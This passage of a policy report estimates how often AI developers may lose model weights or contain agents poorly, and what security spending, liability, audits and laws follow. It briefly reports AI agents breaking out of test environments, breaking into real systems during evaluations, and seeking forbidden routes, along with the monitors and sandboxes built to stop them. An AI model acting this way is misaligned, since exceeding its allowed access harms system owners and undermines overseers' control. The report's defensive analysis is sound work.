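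If average laboratory infection rates don't carry over easily to a virus laboratory like Ron Fouchier's, they should carry over even less easily to a software company. Leveson and colleagues argue more generally that comparing likelihoods makes sense only for similar hazards. A fever caught from a needle is not much like a break-in at a third party's database.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) defends grouping advanced AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people within months. That is a good argument for similar reporting rules, but it doesn't justify using another field's accident rate for AI, because technologies with equally terrible worst cases can have very different accident rates.

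Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ. It can provide concepts, show which past mistakes to avoid, and make ambitious policies conceivable. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a strong defense of studying nuclear history, but none of these uses involves a rate, and predicting that AI developers will lose secrets 2 percent of the time each year requires the two cases to be closely alike.

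A better defense of using rates from weapons programs and laboratories is that the alternative is often a guess. An analyst can start with the historical rate and adjust it as evidence from AI developers accumulates.

### Which rates to use

AI developers' own record is long enough for a rough check on theft of secrets. Google started its main deep learning group in 2011, and its engineer Linwei Ding began taking files in 2022. OpenAI started in late 2015, and a hacker copied its internal discussions in early 2023. Anthropic started in 2021 and has had no publicly known theft. That makes two first thefts in about 24 developer-years, or 8 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 30 percent.

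The interval overlaps the 0.8 to 4.7 percent for nuclear programs, so the historical rate passes this weak test. That rate may be too low for AI developers, although neither theft was as serious as the loss of a bomb design, and only Ding was an insider. For a new developer, 2 percent a year is a reasonable minimum for the chance of losing important secrets. The chance of losing a leading model's weights should be lower, because weights are only one of the secrets a developer can lose and are usually among the best guarded.

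Historical causes are a better guide to misconfigured barriers than historical rates. Human error causes most laboratory exposures, and a misunderstanding over internet access contributed to most of the AI incidents involving the contractor Irregular. The best rate to use is probably incidents per test environment, since one wrong setting can affect every run inside it. No developer has published how many environments it uses, so an analyst has to use rates per run instead.

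AI developers, like weapons programs, can be slow to detect incidents, which is a reason to distrust low counts, although the delays are much shorter than they were for the atomic spies. A count of AI incidents that happened in the past year is probably incomplete, while a count of those that happened five years ago should be missing fewer of the incidents that left logs.

Staff death rates carry over worst, because a model under test poses no physical danger to the engineer testing it. As with the remotely operated experiments at Los Alamos, a staff injury rate would be almost no help in estimating how often an AI developer loses control of a model.

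## What would these rates imply for spending on security and containment?

Suppose the theft of an AI developer's best model would do $50 billion of damage. At the theft rates in the nuclear record, the developer should spend very roughly $60 million to $300 million a year on extra protection. If it counted only its own share of the damage, it would spend much less and might reasonably spend nothing. Nobody can estimate the damage well, so the method is more reliable than these dollar figures.

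### From a rate to a yearly budget

The expected yearly loss from an event is its chance of happening in a year multiplied by the damage it would do. A 2 percent yearly chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Extra security spending is worthwhile only while each added dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. Spending $1 billion a year would be too much, because some risk would remain and the last improvements cost the most.

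The example below makes three assumptions:

- A theft of the model's weights would cost the developer $10 billion in lost business and cost outsiders $40 billion, about four times the White House's estimate of the damage from NotPetya.
- With its present security, the developer faces a theft rate of 0.5, 2 or 5 percent a year. This is the range for a nuclear program's first known loss of secrets, and the rate for weights alone may be lower.
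- An extra $50 million a year would halve the theft rate, $100 million would cut it to a third, and $150 million to a quarter.

If the expected loss is *E* million dollars a year and the developer spends an extra *z* million, the remaining loss is *E*/(1 + *z*/50). That loss plus the extra spending is lowest when *z* = 50(√(*E*/50) − 1). If *E* is 50 or less, the best extra spending is zero.

| Theft rate per year | Expected loss to the developer | Best extra spending for the developer alone | Expected loss to everyone | Best extra spending for everyone |
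|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50 million | $0 | $250 million | $62 million |
| 2% | $200 million | $50 million | $1 billion | $174 million |
| 5% | $500 million | $108 million | $2.5 billion | $304 million |

At the middle rate, a developer that counted only its own losses would cut the annual risk of theft to 1 percent, while one that counted everyone's losses would cut it to about 0.45 percent.

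These sums are in addition to existing security spending. The nuclear programs lost secrets despite guards, fences and background checks, so their loss rate already reflects those protections.

The same method works for containment. Anthropic's first review found one harmful run in 23,500. If such a run did $1 million of damage on average, the expected loss would be about $43 per run. One check of a test environment's network settings covers every run in it, so a $10,000 check on an environment that hosts 10,000 runs costs $1 per run. The check would pay for itself if it prevented one-fortieth of the expected loss.

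### The 37 percent rule

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the model behind the theft example. In the model, a company can't change the probability of an attack, but it can spend money to reduce its vulnerability, which is the probability that an attack succeeds. Gordon and Loeb calculated the best amount to spend for two families of curves relating spending to vulnerability. In both, it never exceeded 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss the company would expect without the extra spending.

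The number is easiest to derive from their second family, in which each extra dollar removes the same proportion, *a*, of the remaining risk. Spending *z* dollars then reduces an expected loss of *E* to *E*e^(−*az*), and the best amount to spend is ln(*aE*)/*a*. As a share of *E*, that is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *aE*. This share is largest when *x* = e, where it equals 1/e.

In the theft example, where returns diminish faster, the ceiling is 25 percent of the expected loss. The developer reaches that ceiling at the middle rate, when it spends $50 million against an expected loss of $200 million.

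The second family also implies that the most vulnerable information may not be worth protecting. In one of Gordon and Loeb's numerical examples, spending made sense only if an attack had between about a 10 and a 70 percent chance of success. Above 70 percent, a reasonable budget reduced that chance too little to justify the expense. Some AI research may be this vulnerable. In its work on protecting algorithmic insights, RAND points out that the most valuable ideas are often compact and easy to transfer, so they can leak through many channels, such as a researcher explaining one over dinner.

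The 37 percent rule depends on assumptions that often fail for AI developers. Gordon and Loeb assumed the company is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion like a certain loss of $10 million. They excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets because few people are risk-neutral about those. A cautious developer or government could justify spending more than 37 percent of the expected loss to secure a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

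They also assumed that spending can rise smoothly, with no large fixed costs, but strong security often has to be bought as a package. Suppose a secure facility costs $1 billion a year and cuts the theft rate by 90 percent. In the example, it would prevent $900 million of expected loss at the middle rate, slightly less than it costs. At the high rate it would prevent $2.25 billion, so if the only alternative were to spend nothing extra, the developer should build it, even though it would cost 40 percent of the expected loss.

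Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held for every curve that met their conditions. Willemson showed that it does not in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. He constructed a curve on which a finite sum removes nearly all the risk and the best level of spending approached 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the best level approached 100 percent. In that case the risk falls almost in a straight line as spending rises, so a company that has a reason to start spending also has a reason to continue until nearly all the risk is gone.

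Mathematicians have since shown that the rule holds for many other curves, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later explanation of the model. The rule is a reasonable check on an ordinary company's security budget. But nobody has measured the curve for model weights, so the rule can't show that an AI developer is spending too much.

### The most important input

The answer depends most on the damage from a theft, because that input has the widest plausible range. In the next table, one input changes at a time from a baseline of a 2 percent theft rate, $50 billion of total damage and a cost of $50 million to halve the rate.

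| Input | Low and high values | Best extra spending |
|---|---|---|
| Theft rate per year | 0.5% to 5% | $62 million to $304 million |
| Cost of halving the rate | $5 million to $500 million | $66 million to $207 million |
| Total damage | $1 billion to $1 trillion | $0 to $950 million |

A stolen model might do little harm if the thief already had a similar one, or enormous harm if it helped someone make a biological weapon. Historical theft rates don't show which is more likely. A developer would learn more about how much to spend on security from studying what a thief could do with the model than from refining the 2 percent figure.

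These rates are sometimes uncertain. In the late 2000s, the US government planned a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to study foot-and-mouth disease and other animal diseases. A 2010 National Research Council review concluded that the government's risk assessment implied a nearly 70 percent chance, over 50 years, of an escape and outbreak that would cost $9 billion to $50 billion. That is about a 2.4 percent chance each year, or an expected annual loss of $200 million to $1.2 billion.

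The designers then strengthened the plans, and a new assessment in 2012 put the chance at 0.11 percent over 50 years. The expected loss fell to between $200,000 and $1.1 million a year. The first estimate would have easily justified spending hundreds of millions of dollars on extra containment, while the second would not have justified another $10 million a year. The council's reviewers doubted the new figure, and a change that large probably reflected optimistic assumptions as well as better engineering.

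### Five developers and one theft

A government cares more about whether thieves rob any developer than about whether they rob a particular one. If *m* developers each face a theft rate of *r* a year and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*mrt*).

| Theft rate per year | One developer, three years | Five developers, three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 7% |
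| 2% | 6% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% | 53% |
| 5.9% | 16% | 59% |
| 8% | 21% | 70% |

The 5.9 percent rate comes from the hypothetical case of four thefts among nine programs in ten years, and the 8 percent rate from the AI developers' short record.

Thefts from AI developers are unlikely to be fully independent, because several developers may use the same cloud company, software or contractor. One flaw could then expose them all, as mistakes by the contractor Irregular did in cyber evaluations. If all five developers were always robbed together, the chance of a theft at a rate of 5.9 percent a year would be 16 percent instead of 59, but every theft would take five models. The true chance is probably between 16 and 59 percent.

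The formula also shows that one company's better security does little to lower the overall chance of theft. A thief who wants any leading model can go to whichever developer has the weakest security. If one of five developers made theft ten times less likely, the three-year chance of at least one theft, at 5.9 percent a year per developer, would fall only from 59 to 52 percent. If all five did so, it would fall to about 8 percent.

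### When outsiders bear the damage

The Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction, can make it rational for companies to spend less on cybersecurity than would be best for society. In the theft example, a developer that considers only its own losses stops spending at $50 million at the middle rate, because one more dollar would prevent only a dollar of those losses, even though it would prevent five dollars of losses overall.

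The gap probably grows at higher levels of security. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that each further layer costs much more than the last, while benefits such as national security go mostly to people outside the company. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team called this kind of incentive problem one reason security is so hard to fix.

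If liability always made developers pay in full for damage to outsiders, a developer's best budget would match society's. In practice, a victim might never learn that a stolen model had caused the damage. If the developer expected to pay for only a quarter of outsiders' losses, its best extra spending at the middle rate would rise from $50 million to about $91 million, still well short of the $174 million that would be best for society. Liability also can't make a company pay more than it owns, so it works worst for the largest disasters.

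Insurance turns a rare loss into a yearly bill, which managers find harder to ignore. An insurer can also offer lower premiums to developers with better security. But if a company isn't liable for harm to outsiders, it has no reason to insure against that harm. Insurance can also make a company careless if the insurer can't see what the company is doing.

Audits help with that last problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit, each relying less on the company's own statements than the one before. It recommends the first level for leading AI systems generally and, soon, the second for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. The paper also calls on governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require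 developers that sell to the state to carry explicit coverage.

An audit doesn't change who bears the losses from a theft, so on its own it gives a developer only a reputational reason to spend more. A security rule works more directly because it sets a minimum standard for every company, which also keeps careful developers from being at a competitive disadvantage to careless ones. But rules go out of date. The CIA's network met every agency requirement in force when an employee copied the agency's hacking tools.

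### What current law requires

American state laws mostly require developers to describe their security, not to meet a particular standard. California's law requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

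Under the law, a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. That makes sense for a law about externalities, because shareholders already have a reason to protect their money. It makes less sense that developers have to report stolen weights only after someone has died or been injured. By then, other developers may have lost months when they could have fixed the same weakness.

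New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and exempts companies that only use or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Large developers must publish their cybersecurity practices, and the state's attorney general can enforce some of their duties (Davis Polk). These developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (Pozza, Scott and White). Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from the final version and reduced the fines (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

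An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further, requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The European Union comes closest to requiring a level of protection. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to have "adequate" cybersecurity. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. Companies that sign the code must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. They must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days. Neither the Act nor the code requires RAND's level 4 or 5, so a developer could comply and still be unable to stop a determined state.

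### What organizations spend now

The agency that maintains American nuclear warheads received about $17 billion for weapons work in fiscal year 2023. It spent roughly $870 million of that, or 5 percent, on guards, fences, alarms and other physical security. Including information technology and cybersecurity raises the share to nearly 8 percent. These percentages are a poor target for AI developers, who have fewer buildings to guard and far larger computing bills. Their security spending should depend on the expected loss rather than the size of the rest of their budget.

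High-containment laboratories can be expensive to build. One in Kansas cost about $1.25 billion, almost three times an early estimate. Part of the increase paid for stronger containment and tornado protection, but delays and inflation also contributed.

AI developers rarely disclose what they spend on security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the effort involved. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide push to improve its defenses and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It stopped developing most new product features, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

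Three months of work by 150 engineers would cost about $38 million, assuming $1 million per engineer per year. This is slightly less than the extra spending that would be best for the developer itself in the middle case. Delaying products may well have cost more than the salaries. But this effort was temporary, while the budget in the example recurs every year.

Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where its models broke into real systems. A larger budget would have helped only if part of it had gone toward securing evaluations.

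### Which measures to buy first

Giving staff the authority to stop work probably provides the most protection per dollar. If pausing a test costs $50,000 in lost time and letting a real escape continue would cost $10 million on average, staff should pause whenever they think an alert has more than a 0.5 percent chance of being real. OpenAI's on-call team let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

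The cheapest way to prevent theft is to give fewer people access, which costs little and is mainly an inconvenience. Most known thieves in the weapons programs were insiders, and those with the widest access gave away the most. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions also helps, though it would not stop two people working together.

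The next priority is faster detection, which helps much more with containing agents than with preventing theft. An agent may need hours to do serious damage, so an alert within minutes can prevent most of it. Detection helps against theft mainly if it interrupts the transfer, because a thief may need only one successful copy. Anthropic now uses a monitor that, when an agent tries to break out, blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

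Several independent barriers cost more than one, but they are the only protection when one fails without anyone noticing. They must be different enough that one mistake cannot defeat them all, as with Ron Fouchier's laboratory precautions, so two copies of the same firewall protect much less than two different kinds of barrier. Anthropic found that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI now puts risky code inside a virtual machine and restricts its network access at two separate points.

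Some extra barriers cost almost nothing. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its standard product software and instructions could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the ExploitGym test. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that a model might discover are false. It also asks them to check that each task has a solution, because agents often look for forbidden routes when the permitted ones don't work. A sealed network is still needed alongside these steps.

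Reporting near misses is cheap, but it only helps if someone acts on the reports. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. Sharing incidents between companies has a better record so far, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover break-ins by its own models.

The experts that Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance. The historical record offers little evidence on whether such a strategy works, because the states that employed the atomic spies were rarely deterred, and nobody can count the thefts that deterrence prevented. The rankings are also based on the opinions of a little over 20 people rather than on measured results.

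### The limits of money

AI developers can't reach the highest level of security quickly just by spending more. Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach RAND's level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with private investment. Level 5, the highest, would take at least five years and require government help, such as secure sites and counterintelligence. They don't estimate the cost of level 4 or 5. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and could profit from their recommendations. They disclose this conflict, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

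The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes engineers from leading developers, wants developers to be able to reach security level 5 sooner, by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, automated AI research will probably arrive before level 5.

The delays are mostly physical and organizational. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the task force, calls for a network with no outside connections, in buildings that meet standards for handling secret intelligence. The weights would be kept in even more isolated enclosures inside it. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and chip makers need years to add them. Private companies may also be unable to vet employees well enough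 without government help.

Such security would slow useful work, including work on safety. Under the draft, researchers would have to study a model's internal workings inside the enclosures, where every program needs testing and approval before it runs. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because large transfers between enclosures would have to travel on encrypted drives. If only one developer adopted these rules, it could fall behind less careful rivals, and its safety research might then have less influence on the most capable models.

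Delay is also expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late would cost more than $500 million over the center's lifetime, which is more than any of the yearly security budgets in the theft example. A developer should therefore count delay as a cost of security, because a measure that fits the security team's budget may not be worthwhile once delay is included.

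This argument is much stronger against applying level 5 to every model now than against preparing for it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a developer will soon have a model whose theft would do $500 billion of damage. At a theft rate of 2 percent a year, security that prevented 90 percent of thefts would avoid an expected $9 billion of damage a year. If that security cost $1 billion a year to run, being able to start it a year earlier would be worth $8 billion if the developer had such a model, or $1.6 billion after allowing for the 20 percent chance. That could justify ordering better chips and designing secure buildings before anyone knows whether the developer will need them.
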